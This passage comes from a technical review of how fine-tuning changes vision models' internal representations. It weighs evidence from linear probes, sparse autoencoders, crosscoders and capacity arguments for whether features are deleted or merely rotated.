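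Mukhoti and colleagues describe DTD, a texture dataset, as the exception to the losses from fine-tuning on EuroSAT. Under LP-init-L2SP, probe accuracy on DTD was above its starting value for most of training and ended about where it started. They suggest that the encoder may have learned something useful about textures from the satellite images before it became too specialised. This is weak evidence because it comes from one run with one method. The final gain of 0.05 points is one image in DTD's test set of 1,880, and RESISC45 ended with the same gain.

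Other cases of positive transfer are far larger. Fine-tuning on traffic signs raised probe accuracy on house numbers by 16 to 18 points under five of the six methods, and by 8 points under LP-init-L2SP. Training on handwritten digits also raised accuracy on house numbers, by 11 points under ordinary fine-tuning. Traffic signs probably helped because German speed-limit signs contain printed digits and the pretrained encoder, with only 65.5% on house numbers, had much room for improvement. Fine-tuning on aerial scenes slightly raised accuracy on satellite images under all six methods, but fine-tuning on satellite images lowered accuracy on aerial scenes in most cases.

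Such gains can hide losses when results are averaged. Ordinary fine-tuning on traffic signs lowered probe accuracy on the other eight datasets by an average of 5.9 points. Without the 17-point gain on house numbers, the average drop would be 9.1 points. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 20 points.

### What determines the size of the loss

Ordinary fine-tuning caused the smallest average loss on CIFAR-100 (1.0 points), ImageNet (1.3), car models (1.6) and CIFAR-10 (1.6), and the largest on traffic signs (5.9), handwritten digits (8.8) and house numbers (11.1). A narrow subject doesn't seem to be enough to cause heavy forgetting, since the dataset of only cars is among those that caused the least. These datasets mostly contain ordinary photographs of objects, which resemble the images used to measure the loss and much of what CLIP learned from. Recognising car models may still require many of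 the encoder's general features, while recognising a digit requires few of them. The pattern fits this idea, but Mukhoti and colleagues did not test it.

Longer training doesn't explain the differences. The reported batch size and numbers of passes through the data imply roughly 1,800 weight updates on EuroSAT, 3,900 on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet, yet EuroSAT caused the largest loss of the three. The losses also don't simply reflect how much the network had to learn. Fine-tuning on handwritten digits improved the probe for those digits by only one point, because it was already close to perfect, but lowered probe results elsewhere by nearly nine points.

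The loss also depends on the pretrained model. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ImageNet and tested them on five other datasets, every model lost probe accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning. For ViT-Base models, the average loss was 2.7 points for DINOv2, 2.9 for CLIP and 5.1 for a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The larger version of each model lost less than the smaller one. The masked autoencoder was also pretrained on far fewer images, about 1.3 million, so its greater loss could be due to its training method or its smaller dataset. DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder have no text encoder, so they couldn't have been compared using zero-shot accuracy.

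When a network goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, Mukhoti and colleagues subtract the best probe accuracy that any earlier version reached on D from its current accuracy, so a skill gained in one round counts as forgotten if a later round removes it. In one sequence, they fine-tuned CLIP on house numbers, then on CIFAR-10 and then on aerial scenes. With the ordinary method, the final probe accuracy on house numbers was 90.3%. This counts as forgetting because it was 7.1 points below the earlier peak, but it would count as a gain if compared with the pretrained encoder, which scored about 25 points lower.

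### Later evidence

The benchmark dates from 2023, and Mukhoti and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Its models are older than DINOv3. It appears to include only one training run for each combination of dataset and method, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but a loss of 10 or 20 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues used the same measure, CLIP encoder and ten datasets as Mukhoti and colleagues, and reported an average change of −4.37 points for ordinary fine-tuning. However, their figures for that method match the earlier ones to the second decimal place on all ten datasets, which suggests that they reused those results. These figures therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

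Huang and colleagues provide evidence that the distance an encoder's image vectors move during fine-tuning is an imperfect guide to how much the encoder forgets. They fine-tuned on EuroSAT, comparing their own method for limiting forgetting with LDIFS, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues. Their method let the vectors move further from their pretrained positions but preserved more probe accuracy on other datasets. Forgetting was more closely related to a distance that accounts for how the images are grouped. If every image's vector moves but keeps the same neighbours, the classes can remain separable.

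In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus and colleagues found that as a small CNN learned more groups of classes, some of its features became harder to predict from the activations. So features can deteriorate even when much of the initial loss comes from changed directions. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on small sets of images, which is very different from a large pretrained model fine-tuned once.

### A concept that moved without being lost

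The gorilla study by Nolting and colleagues gives the clearest example of a concept that changed direction but that a linear probe could still detect. They used 45,232 images of 132 wild gorillas, cropped from recordings and labelled by primatologists. At each layer of DINOv3, they averaged the activations over all tokens, which gave 768 numbers per image, and trained a probe to distinguish males from females. They trained the probes on 46 adults and tested them on 21 adults that were absent from both the fine-tuning and the probe training.

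The AUROC, which barely changed with fine-tuning, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen male image a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen female image. Combining all the images of each animal raised the best AUROC from 0.91 to 0.97. The probe still separated the sexes well in the middle and late layers when it was trained on only 46 images, one per gorilla, so it is unlikely that it had merely memorised many views of particular animals.

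In the last layer, the probe directions for sex before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, which is hard to interpret by itself. Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even the last-layer directions were still related. Two very different probe directions can also work almost equally well if the activations contain several cues to the same concept. Swapping the probes between the two models is more informative, and it clearly reduced accuracy only near the output. For age, middle-layer probes transferred better from one model to the other than in reverse.

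Fine-tuning therefore preserved much of the original arrangement and changed it mainly in the last layers. Newly trained probes alone would have missed this change. Using them together with the probes trained before fine-tuning shows that the network still represents the concept, but differently.

This result is consistent with the losses in CLIP. Sex affects a gorilla's build and face, so it is visible in the fine-tuning images and can help to tell individuals apart. Satellite images contain no cars or violins, so training on them doesn't reinforce those distinctions in the same way. The sex probe is also an easier test, because it needs only one direction to separate two sexes, while classifying CIFAR-100 images requires enough information to separate 100 classes. A general blurring of the representation could therefore lower the CIFAR-100 score well before the sex score. Probing the fine-tuned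 gorilla model for cars, textures and traffic signs would show whether it had lost concepts that gorilla images don't contain.

### From readable information to use

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information, so Nolting and colleagues tested this by steering the gorilla model. They added the sex direction in layer 9 of 12, where steering best combined a strong effect with little disruption. Fewer than 1% of the steered images ended up outside the normal range of the model's outputs. At the greatest steering strengths, nearly all did, and the apparent effect was no longer meaningful.

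The test excluded all other images of the same gorilla from the possible matches because, as Nolting and colleagues explain, images of one animal cluster so tightly that steering would otherwise be impossible. The 24% figure for switched matches therefore describes which other gorilla is most similar in the model's features. It doesn't mean the push would make the model misidentify a quarter of the animals in normal use, when earlier photographs of the right gorilla are available. Still, random pushes had a much weaker effect, which is good evidence that the sex direction influences the similarity between animals.

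Mukhoti and colleagues did not run a corresponding test on CLIP. Their results show which classes a new linear classifier can separate, which is what matters to someone who plans to attach a new head to the encoder, but not which of the surviving features the EuroSAT classifier uses to label satellite images.

### What a probe may be detecting

A probe can also learn something other than the concept in its label. Nolting and colleagues traced the sex probe's decisions back to image regions and found that most of the relevant regions were on the face and body parts that differ between the sexes. In images of females nursing an infant, the infant was often highlighted too. An infant is a good clue that the adult is female, but a probe that relies on it is partly measuring whether an infant is present. Testing the probe separately on females with and without infants would show how much its accuracy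 depends on this possible shortcut.

Nolting and colleagues found a more obvious version of this problem in their polar bear dataset. Two of the zoos kept only females, so a probe could predict sex from the background. Holding out one bear at a time doesn't solve this, because other bears from the same zoo remain in the training data. Holding out a whole zoo gave an AUROC of 1.0, but the test set had only two bears, and the researchers treat the result as preliminary. If a network stopped encoding the animals' sex during fine-tuning but still encoded the enclosures, probe accuracy might not change, which would hide the loss.

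Another difficulty is that probes learn from labelled examples, so they can recognise a class that the network never learned. *Lost or Hidden?* and the CLIP benchmark compare against an earlier version of the same network, which shows whether the classes have become harder to separate but can't show that the same features still separate them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) illustrates why a suitable reference matters. It tests seven methods for unlearning, the deliberate removal of a class from a trained network, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Several methods reduced the network's accuracy on the unwanted class to zero, but a linear probe could still recognise the class well.

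A probe may succeed to some extent even on a network trained without the class, for example by recognising cats from features that serve for dogs and horses, so its success alone doesn't show that a network has only stopped giving the answer. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore includes a retrained network in the comparison. SCRUB came close to the retrained network on the probe test, while other methods with the same zero accuracy at the output did not. The useful evidence of retained information is how much better a probe scores on a network than on such a reference network.

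### Information that the chosen probe doesn't test

Linear-probe accuracy can fall even if the network still encodes the classes, because the encoding may be one that no weighted sum can separate. For example, if one class has high values on exactly one of two neurons and another has high values on both or neither, a linear probe can't distinguish them, but a small non-linear network can. Filus and colleagues checked for something similar by replacing their linear map from new activations to old ones with a simple non-linear one, which gave no significant improvement. This makes hidden non-linear information a less likely explanation in their experiment, but it is little evidence about larger vision transformers.

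Probe results also depend on which layer is probed. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their probes on the encoder's final output, so a texture could be easy to read in layer 4 but lost by layer 12, and their measure would count it as forgotten. That is reasonable for a user who sees only the output, but it doesn't show that the whole network has lost the texture. The gorilla study's layer-by-layer probes can distinguish a texture lost throughout the network from one lost only in later layers.

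The main limitation of a probe is that it tests only classes that somebody has labelled. Mukhoti and colleagues chose a varied set of ten datasets, but three involve digits or signs and two consist of images taken from above. An average over these doesn't directly measure how well the network can still distinguish musical instruments, facial expressions or hospital equipment. Accuracy on a whole dataset is also a coarse measure of concepts. The 9.8-point fall in accuracy on CIFAR-100 could mean that the network became slightly worse at distinguishing all the classes or almost completely lost the ability to distinguish a few, and it doesn't identify the colours, shapes or parts involved. Mukhoti and colleagues leave open what should count as a concept and how finely to divide it.

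On easy datasets, probe accuracy can make a loss look smaller than it is, so the error rate is more informative. After ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT, probe accuracy on handwritten digits fell by only 1.3 points, but the error rate doubled from about 1.35% to 2.71%. The error rate on CIFAR-10 also doubled, from about 5% to 10%. Testing on a harder set of images might make such losses clearer still.

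## Tracking features with sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of features from a network's activations, so unlike a linear probe, it needs no labels. Researchers can train one on a pretrained model and then track thousands of features through fine-tuning, including features they hadn't thought to look for.

### How a Top-k sparse autoencoder works

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained SAEs on the vectors that CLIP's image encoder outputs. They used the Top-k type, which consists of an encoder and a decoder:

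s = TopK(Er)

r̃ = Ds

Here r is the vector of d numbers for one image. The encoder matrix E turns it into p scores, one for each dictionary entry, where p is larger than d. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction of one entry in the space of image vectors. The decoder multiplies the columns of the k active entries by their scores and adds them up, and the sum r̃ is the SAE's approximation of r. Training adjusts E and D to make this approximation as close as possible over a large set of images.

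For CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, d is 512, p is 2,048 and k is 16, so the SAE must represent each picture as a mixture of 16 directions out of 2,048. Because this limit is so tight, training favours directions that are useful for many pictures, such as one for ladders or red paint. The entries are unlabelled, so researchers interpret them by looking at the images that activate them most. In this dictionary, entry 595 responds to schooners and entry 1898 to pirate ships.

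Other SAEs use an L1 penalty in the training loss instead of a fixed k. The penalty grows with the sum of the entries' activations, so training pushes most of them to zero. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* describes a large SAE of this kind, with 49,152 entries, for the eleventh of CLIP's 12 layers. The SAE processes each image token separately, so researchers can see where in a picture an entry is active.

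### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without using a dictionary. For each model, one subtracts the average image vector from all the others and then takes the dot product of every pair of images. The result is a table of how similar the images are to each other in that model. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two models' tables, K and L:

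CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching cells in K and L, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared cells. Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, so CKA stays at 1. Multiplying them all by the same number also leaves CKA at 1, but stretching only some directions lowers it.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how badly a dictionary reconstructs a set of vectors xᵢ:

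FVU = Σ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

The numerator is the dictionary's squared error, and the denominator is the error from using the average vector x̄ for every image. A perfect dictionary scores 0, one that does no better than the average scores 1, and one that does worse scores above 1.

To measure feature overlap, Morelli and colleagues pass each image through both models, apply the same SAE to both vectors, and calculate the share of active entries that the two SAE outputs have in common. They then average this share over the images.

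### A CLIP dictionary applied to fine-tuned CLIP

Morelli and colleagues trained their SAE once, on the original CLIP, and applied it unchanged to versions tuned on ImageNet. Standard fine-tuning updated the image encoder and a linear head for 10 passes through the data. Weight averaging took the mean of the original and the fine-tuned weights. A third version added an L2 penalty, λ‖r − r₀‖², to the loss to keep the encoder's vector r for each image close to the original encoder's vector r₀.

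| Model | CKA with original CLIP | FVU | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weight averaging | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with L2 penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

The CKA of 0.40 means standard fine-tuning greatly changed which images are similar to each other. At an FVU of 1.28, the dictionary's squared error is 28% larger than the total variance, so using the average vector for every image would be a better approximation. An overlap of 0.19 corresponds to about 3 of the 16 active entries, or about 5 if the share is of all entries active in either model, which the definition also seems to allow. Both counts are far above chance, since two random sets of 16 entries would share 0.125 entries on average.

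Weight averaging restores much of the original arrangement of the images. The averaged model is closer to the original CLIP than to the fine-tuned model, with which it has a CKA of 0.59. But the dictionary fails to capture 65% of the averaged model's variance, compared with 22% for the original CLIP. With the L2 penalty, the arrangement of the images and the dictionary's accuracy change little, but about a third of the active dictionary entries are different.

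### Whether fine-tuning erased 80% of the concepts

Morelli and colleagues interpret the overlap of 0.19 to mean that standard fine-tuning erased about 80% of semantic concepts. However, the overlap is an average over images, not a count of the dictionary entries that have stopped responding. The ladder entry could drop out of the top 16 for most images of fire engines and still be active for images of building sites. All 2,048 entries could remain in use even at an overlap of 0.19.

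In the version with the L2 penalty, overlap falls considerably even though the image vectors keep almost the same arrangement as before, so the model probably hasn't lost a third of its concepts. Morelli and colleagues conclude that it adapts which features it uses. Some of the turnover may also come from the cut-off at 16 entries. If the 16th and 17th highest scores for an image are 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change can swap them. Weighting each entry by its score would show how much of the turnover involves such weak entries.

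A more basic problem is that, as Filus and colleagues found, an entry can fall silent while the network still encodes its feature. Suppose a feature has strength f in an image and feature vector φ, and the matching row of the encoder matrix is e. The feature then adds this amount to the entry's score:

f (e · φ) = f ‖e‖ ‖φ‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between e and φ. The contribution vanishes if fine-tuning shrinks φ to zero, or if φ keeps its length but rotates until it is perpendicular to the fixed e. TopK then selects another entry instead, because it always takes the 16 highest scores, even if the entries fit poorly.

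*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a similar study of a language model, defends fixed dictionaries by arguing that since the SAE does not adapt, any change in its output reflects a real change in the model. That is correct, but the change may be a rotation of the feature rather than a change in its strength.

The FVU of 1.28 suggests that fine-tuning did more to CLIP than delete features. If it had only deleted features, the remaining ones would still point in directions that the dictionary contains. If it had removed 80% of the variance that the dictionary captures and kept all of the uncaptured 22%, the FVU would have risen to about 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.156) = 0.59. Because the FVU is higher than that, the new vectors must have directions, lengths or an average that the dictionary does not fit. For example, adding one constant vector to every image's representation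 could push the FVU above 1 without removing any information.

An FVU above 1 also indicates that the active entries no longer describe the image vectors well, so there is little reason to treat them as a list of the concepts that survived. Morelli and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that standard fine-tuning shifts the geometry so much that a fixed SAE can hardly support a meaningful comparison. They say they can compare the features of the version with the L2 penalty to the original ones because its FVU is low. By that standard, one can interpret the overlap of 0.67 but not the overlap of 0.19.

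Even drastic pruning of language models has produced FVUs well below the 1.28 measured for CLIP after fine-tuning on ImageNet, though the models and layers are too different for an exact comparison. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied dictionaries made for intact models to versions with the smallest 50% of their weights set to zero. The FVU rose from 0.011 to 0.077 for Gemma 3 1B and from 0.267 to 0.533 for Gemma 2 2B.

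CKA doesn't settle the question either. The value of 0.40 does rule out a plain rotation of the whole representation, because that would have left CKA at 1. But uneven stretching can lower it just as much. Take a layer with ten independent features of equal strength, and let fine-tuning make one of them five times as strong. CKA falls to 34 / (3.16 × 25.2) = 0.43, although a probe could still read all ten features perfectly. (Morelli and colleagues first scale each image vector to length 1, which this example leaves out.)

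The fine-tuned model's accuracy on other images also makes a loss of 80% hard to believe. Mukhoti and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet lowered probe accuracy on other datasets by only 1.3 points on average. Even zero-shot accuracy, which is sensitive to changes of direction, fell only from 86.7% to 83.1% across four other datasets. Morelli and colleagues took the 83.1% figure from an earlier paper, so it probably describes a different training run. If it also holds for their model, the directions that separate those classes cannot have turned very far, and much of the change in CLIP probably consists of stretched or added components.

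### A test that would separate rotation from deletion

If a second dictionary, trained on the fine-tuned model, has no match for an entry in the first, that is only weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the feature. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows why with a linear autoencoder. If D is a decoder with perpendicular columns of length 1 and Q is a rotation, the decoders D and DQ give the same reconstructions, but their entries have different activations. Sparsity narrows the choice of directions but does not guarantee that two separately trained dictionaries will divide up the activations in the same way.

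The same proof points to a better test. Any linear readout of the original entries has an exact equivalent after the rotation, with weights Qᵀa in place of a. So instead of asking whether an old entry still fires, one can try to predict its old activation from the new model's vectors:

1. Run a varied set of images through the original model and record how strongly one entry, say the one for ladders, responds to each.
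2. Run the same images through the fine-tuned model and fit a linear function from its image vectors to those recorded responses.
3. Measure how well the function predicts the original responses to new images.

If the ladder feature has only changed direction, the prediction from the fine-tuned model's vectors should be about as accurate as one made by the same kind of function from the original model's vectors. If fine-tuning has deleted the feature, the function can use only signs of things that often appear with ladders, such as fire engines. Testing a network trained on ImageNet from scratch would show how well such substitutes work. The images should include subjects outside ImageNet, because features irrelevant to the new task are the most likely to fade.

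This resembles the linear map that Filus and colleagues used on their small CNN. Morelli and colleagues report no such test for CLIP, so the number of features it lost remains unknown.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the need to match two dictionaries by training one on both models at once. It takes the activations of both models for the same input and converts them into a single set of entry activations fⱼ(x). Two decoders then reconstruct the two models:

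original activation ≈ f₁(x)u₁ + f₂(x)u₂ + … + b

fine-tuned activation ≈ f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + c

Entry j therefore has one activation for each input but two vectors, uⱼ for the original model and vⱼ for the fine-tuned one. (The constant vectors b and c do not depend on the input.) Researchers can compare the lengths of the two vectors with the relative norm difference:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖uⱼ‖, ‖vⱼ‖)]

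This value is 0.5 for vectors of equal length, 0 if only the original model uses the entry and 1 if only the fine-tuned model does. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify entries with values from 0 to 0.1 as specific to the original model, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and 0.9 to 1 as specific to the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning shortens a vector from length 2 to length 1, the value is 0.25, which lies between the first two categories.

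If fine-tuning rotates a violin feature by 80 degrees, a well-trained crosscoder can represent it with one entry whose two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.17. If fine-tuning deletes the feature, the fine-tuned model's vector, v, shrinks to almost nothing and Δ approaches 0. In both cases, the feature's entry in a fixed dictionary could stop activating. Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to follow features through a vision transformer's training on successive tasks.

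### Shared features that look new

The crosscoder's own training can produce false differences between the models. The original version uses an L1 penalty, which for entry j is fⱼ(x)(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖). Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared feature look new:

- **Complete shrinkage:** if a feature is weaker in the original model than in the fine-tuned one, the penalty can force its vector u all the way to zero. The crosscoder then simply fails to reconstruct that part of the original activations.
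- **Latent decoupling:** the crosscoder can split a shared feature into an entry with only u and another with only v. If both have activation f, their penalties are f‖u‖ and f‖v‖, which add up to exactly the penalty for one shared entry. Nothing in the penalty therefore favours the shared version.

To check for these errors, Minder and colleagues found the factor β by which each apparently new entry's contribution, fⱼ(x)vⱼ, must be multiplied to best fit the original model's activations. They did the same for the fine-tuned model and divided the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 is evidence that the feature is new, while a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. Applying the test separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses shows which of the two errors occurred.

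They tested this by comparing the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with the same layer of a version fine-tuned for chat. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 entries that seemed specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. Some of its entries that seemed specific to the original model pointed in exactly the same direction as entries that seemed specific to the chat model.

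The remedy is BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the nk strongest activations, so a complex input can use more entries than a simple one. It has no penalty that shrinks the vectors, and it discourages splitting a feature because that would use two of the limited activations where one would do. With BatchTopK, entries that appeared to be new showed almost no sign of either error.

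Minder and colleagues then added groups of entries to the original model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 entries with the highest Δ into two halves. The half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions for the first nine tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. Adding all the crosscoder's entries still left 22% of the gap for those tokens and 41% for full replies, so the dictionary missed much of what fine-tuning had changed.

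The study focused on features that seemed new, but the L1 penalty applies equally to both models. It could also force v to zero for a feature that fine-tuning has only weakened, making the feature look deleted. Anyone using a crosscoder to count lost visual concepts would need to run the same check on features that seem deleted.

Minder and colleagues say that their crosscoders, even with BatchTopK, cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This is because each dictionary entry has a single activation, fⱼ(x), for both models. If fine-tuning makes a vision model reuse its violin direction for glossy brown plumage, a picture of a starling activates that direction only in the fine-tuned model, so one value cannot describe both models. The crosscoder may then create a new entry for plumage in the fine-tuned model, even though the direction is old.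 Comparing the vectors of apparently new entries with those of old ones would help to detect such cases.

### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that narrow fine-tuning often makes only small, infrequent changes to a model's activations. These changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, so training fills the dictionary's limited places with common features that both models share.

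The Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and lets only the other 80% explain this difference. Part of the training data is prompts with replies, half of them written by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models process all of these texts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

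Kassem and colleagues tested the method on 10 language models that researchers had trained to show narrow behaviours, such as treating a false claim as true or not revealing a secret word. For each model, they selected the three entries most specific to the fine-tuned version and added or subtracted their vectors while the model was running. This reliably changed the trained behaviour. Standard crosscoders did not find entries with comparable effects, but a simpler method that analyses activation differences without a dictionary did as well as Delta-Crosscoder.

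All these checks of crosscoders come from language models, and how well they carry over to image classifiers is uncertain. The difference term and the reserved entries would work for any pair of networks with the same architecture, but a classifier produces no replies that could enrich the training data. The problem may also vary between models. CLIP's output changed so much on ImageNet that a crosscoder would be very unlikely to miss the change, whereas DINOv2's neuron labels barely changed when it learned to recognise birds.

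### A gain in breast-cancer features

Dictionaries can reveal features that fine-tuning strengthens as well as those it weakens. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) compared the pretrained encoder of Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on pairs of mammograms and radiology reports, with versions fine-tuned to detect masses and suspicious calcifications, two signs of possible breast cancer. The images came from VinDr-Mammo, a collection of about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients.

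The dictionary has 16,384 entries and covers the last layer of the image encoder, a CNN. For each entry, Nakka averaged the activation over all positions in images with a calcification, and separately in images without one. The two sets of averages were similar in the pretrained model and clearly further apart after fine-tuning. Entry 13867 became the strongest for images with calcifications, and it activated mostly on the calcifications themselves. The averages for images with and without masses also moved apart.

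Fine-tuning also improved the location of the responses. Nakka took the ten entries that were most active for each concept, drew boxes around their strongest responses, and scored how well these matched annotators' boxes on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score over the ten entries rose from 0.03 to 0.17 for masses and from 0.03 to 0.11 for calcifications. The improvement was uneven. Three of the ten entries for masses scored zero after fine-tuning, and entry 15699 responded to an irrelevant background region in both models, whether or not the image contained a calcification.

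The predictions also depended on these entries. In several cases, keeping as few as 10 entries and switching off the rest nearly restored the original accuracy. Switching off more than 10 of the top entries sharply reduced accuracy.

The design favours the fine-tuned model, because Nakka trained the dictionary on the version fine-tuned for calcifications and then applied it to the pretrained one. A feature that the pretrained model encodes in a different direction would appear weak or scattered. The CLIP study had the opposite bias, because its dictionary came from the original model and so fine-tuning was bound to look destructive. The results for masses are less vulnerable to such bias, since the dictionary came from neither of the two models compared.

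Classification accuracy gives a better idea of how much was new after fine-tuning. With SAE-reconstructed activations, the AUROC rose from 0.763 to 0.855 for masses and from 0.933 to 0.979 for calcifications. Replacing the original activations with reconstructed ones lowered performance by less than 2% in either model, so a poor fit to the pretrained model cannot explain the whole gain for masses. For calcifications, a linear classifier could already extract most of the information before fine-tuning. Entry 13867 therefore probably reflects a feature that became stronger or easier to isolate, rather than an ability the pretrained model lacked.

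### Concept-shift vectors

A simpler way to follow a concept is to measure how far the activations for its images move on average. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues did this in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* for LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model that generates text about the image. They fine-tuned LLaVA to focus more on places, colours or sentiments. For a word such as "bus", they used K-means instead of an SAE to group the model's activations into 20 clusters, and treated the centre of each cluster as a concept.

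If aₘ and bₘ are the activations for image m before and after fine-tuning, the concept's shift vector is the average of bₘ − aₘ over the images in its cluster. Adding this vector to the old cluster centre gives the concept's predicted position in the fine-tuned model. To check the prediction, Khayatan and colleagues compared the words the language model associates with the predicted concept to those it associates with the closest matching concept in the fine-tuned model.

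Some concepts kept most of their words and became more specialised, while others changed completely. For most concepts, the predicted position matched the fine-tuned concept better than the original one did, but the recovery was partial. Recovery was best when the images in a cluster had moved in a similar direction. In the model fine-tuned on colours, this consistency had a correlation of 0.65 with recovery.

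A K-means centre is the average position of its images, so adding their average shift gives the average of their new positions. Good recovery therefore means that images which belonged together before fine-tuning still do, as expected if the concept has moved. Poor recovery is harder to interpret, because the images may have split into several more specific concepts without the model losing anything.

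## Why strengthening one feature can weaken another

Masip and colleagues use the geometry of feature vectors to explain why training on birds can weaken a feature for violins. Probes and dictionaries can detect this weakening but can't explain it. An update to a network's weights can rotate a feature vector, change its length, or both. This does harm if it brings the vector closer to those of other features (overlap), if it shortens the vector (fading), or if later layers keep reading the feature in its old direction and at its old strength (readout misalignment).

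Readout misalignment is the easiest of these to repair, because the layer still encodes the feature. A new readout vector can correct for a change in the feature's direction, as the new probe did for the rotated violin and cello photographs. It can also correct for a change in length, such as when the feature's vector doubles and the old readout returns twice the strength. Overlap and fading are more serious because they can limit how well any readout works.

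### Allocated capacity

Masip and colleagues measure how cleanly a layer encodes feature i by its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum covers every feature in the layer, including i. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each overlap with another vector increases the denominator and lowers the capacity. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the layer uses to represent the feature. If the features vary independently and by equal amounts, capacity also equals the squared correlation between the feature's true strength and the value read along its direction.

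Suppose a pretrained layer encodes zebra stripes and barred plumage with vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each feature then has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Fine-tuning on birds doubles the length of the plumage vector and turns neither of them, so their dot product rises from 0.5 to 1:

stripes: 1² / (1² + 1²) = 0.5

plumage: 4² / (4² + 1²) = 0.94

The stripe vector has not changed, but a readout along it now picks up twice as much plumage. The stripe feature's capacity falls by 0.30 while the plumage feature's rises by only 0.14, so the total drops from 1.6 to 1.44. As Scherlis and colleagues prove, the capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions, which is 2 here, but they can add up to less.

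When a layer's capacity is fully used, one feature can gain capacity only if another loses some. In the earlier example of superposition, the red, green and blue vectors share two neurons. Each vector has a capacity of 0.67, for a total of 2, which is the maximum. Doubling the red vector's length raises red's capacity to 0.89 and lowers green's and blue's to 0.44 each.

A feature that loses capacity can still be read out exactly if the layer has enough dimensions for its features. Masip and colleagues treat the loss as irrecoverable because they hold that a perfect linear readout requires perpendicular vectors. But if the stripe vector is (1, 0) and the plumage vector is (0.5, 0.87), the readout (1, −0.58) is perpendicular to the plumage vector and returns the strength of the stripes exactly. It still does so after the plumage vector doubles in length, which lowers the stripes' capacity to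 0.5. With three colours in two dimensions, no such readout exists, because no direction in the plane is perpendicular to both green and blue. Falling capacity therefore makes some loss unavoidable only when the layer has too few dimensions for its features. Otherwise, a newly trained linear probe can find the corrected readout, and its accuracy may hardly change.

### Dividing capacity by importance

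Scherlis and colleagues also worked out which division of capacity gives the lowest loss in a small model with quadratic neurons. The division depends on each feature's importance, which is its weight in the correct answer, and on the features' kurtosis k, which is high when a feature is near zero on most inputs and strong on a few. Features with importance above a threshold λ get a whole dimension each, those below 2λ / (k − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. If k is 11, a feature whose importance is half the threshold gets 0.375 of a dimension, and one below a fifth of the threshold gets none. If k is 3 or less, sharing never lowers the loss, so every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

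The importance a feature needs to get part of a dimension depends on how important the other features are, because the features' capacities must add up to the number of dimensions. If fine-tuning makes plumage features more important, this threshold rises, and another feature may lose its part of a dimension even if its own importance hasn't changed.

This result describes the best arrangement for features that all keep occurring in the data. Bird photographs contain no violins, so a violin feature is inactive on them and causes no errors. Removing it would therefore not lower the loss. Whether training changes the feature anyway depends on the gradient.

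### The gradient on a single feature

To calculate this gradient, Masip and colleagues use what they call the feature-reader model. It has a list of features with known strengths fⱼ, a vector φⱼ for each of them, and an output that reads their sum:

ŷ = w · (f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …)

The vector w corresponds to one row of a classifier's head. Masip and colleagues call it a probe, but it belongs to the model and learns along with the features. The model trains on a new task with the squared error ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the correct label. With step size η, the average update to feature i's vector is:

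Δφᵢ = η (βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ E[fᵢfⱼ]) w

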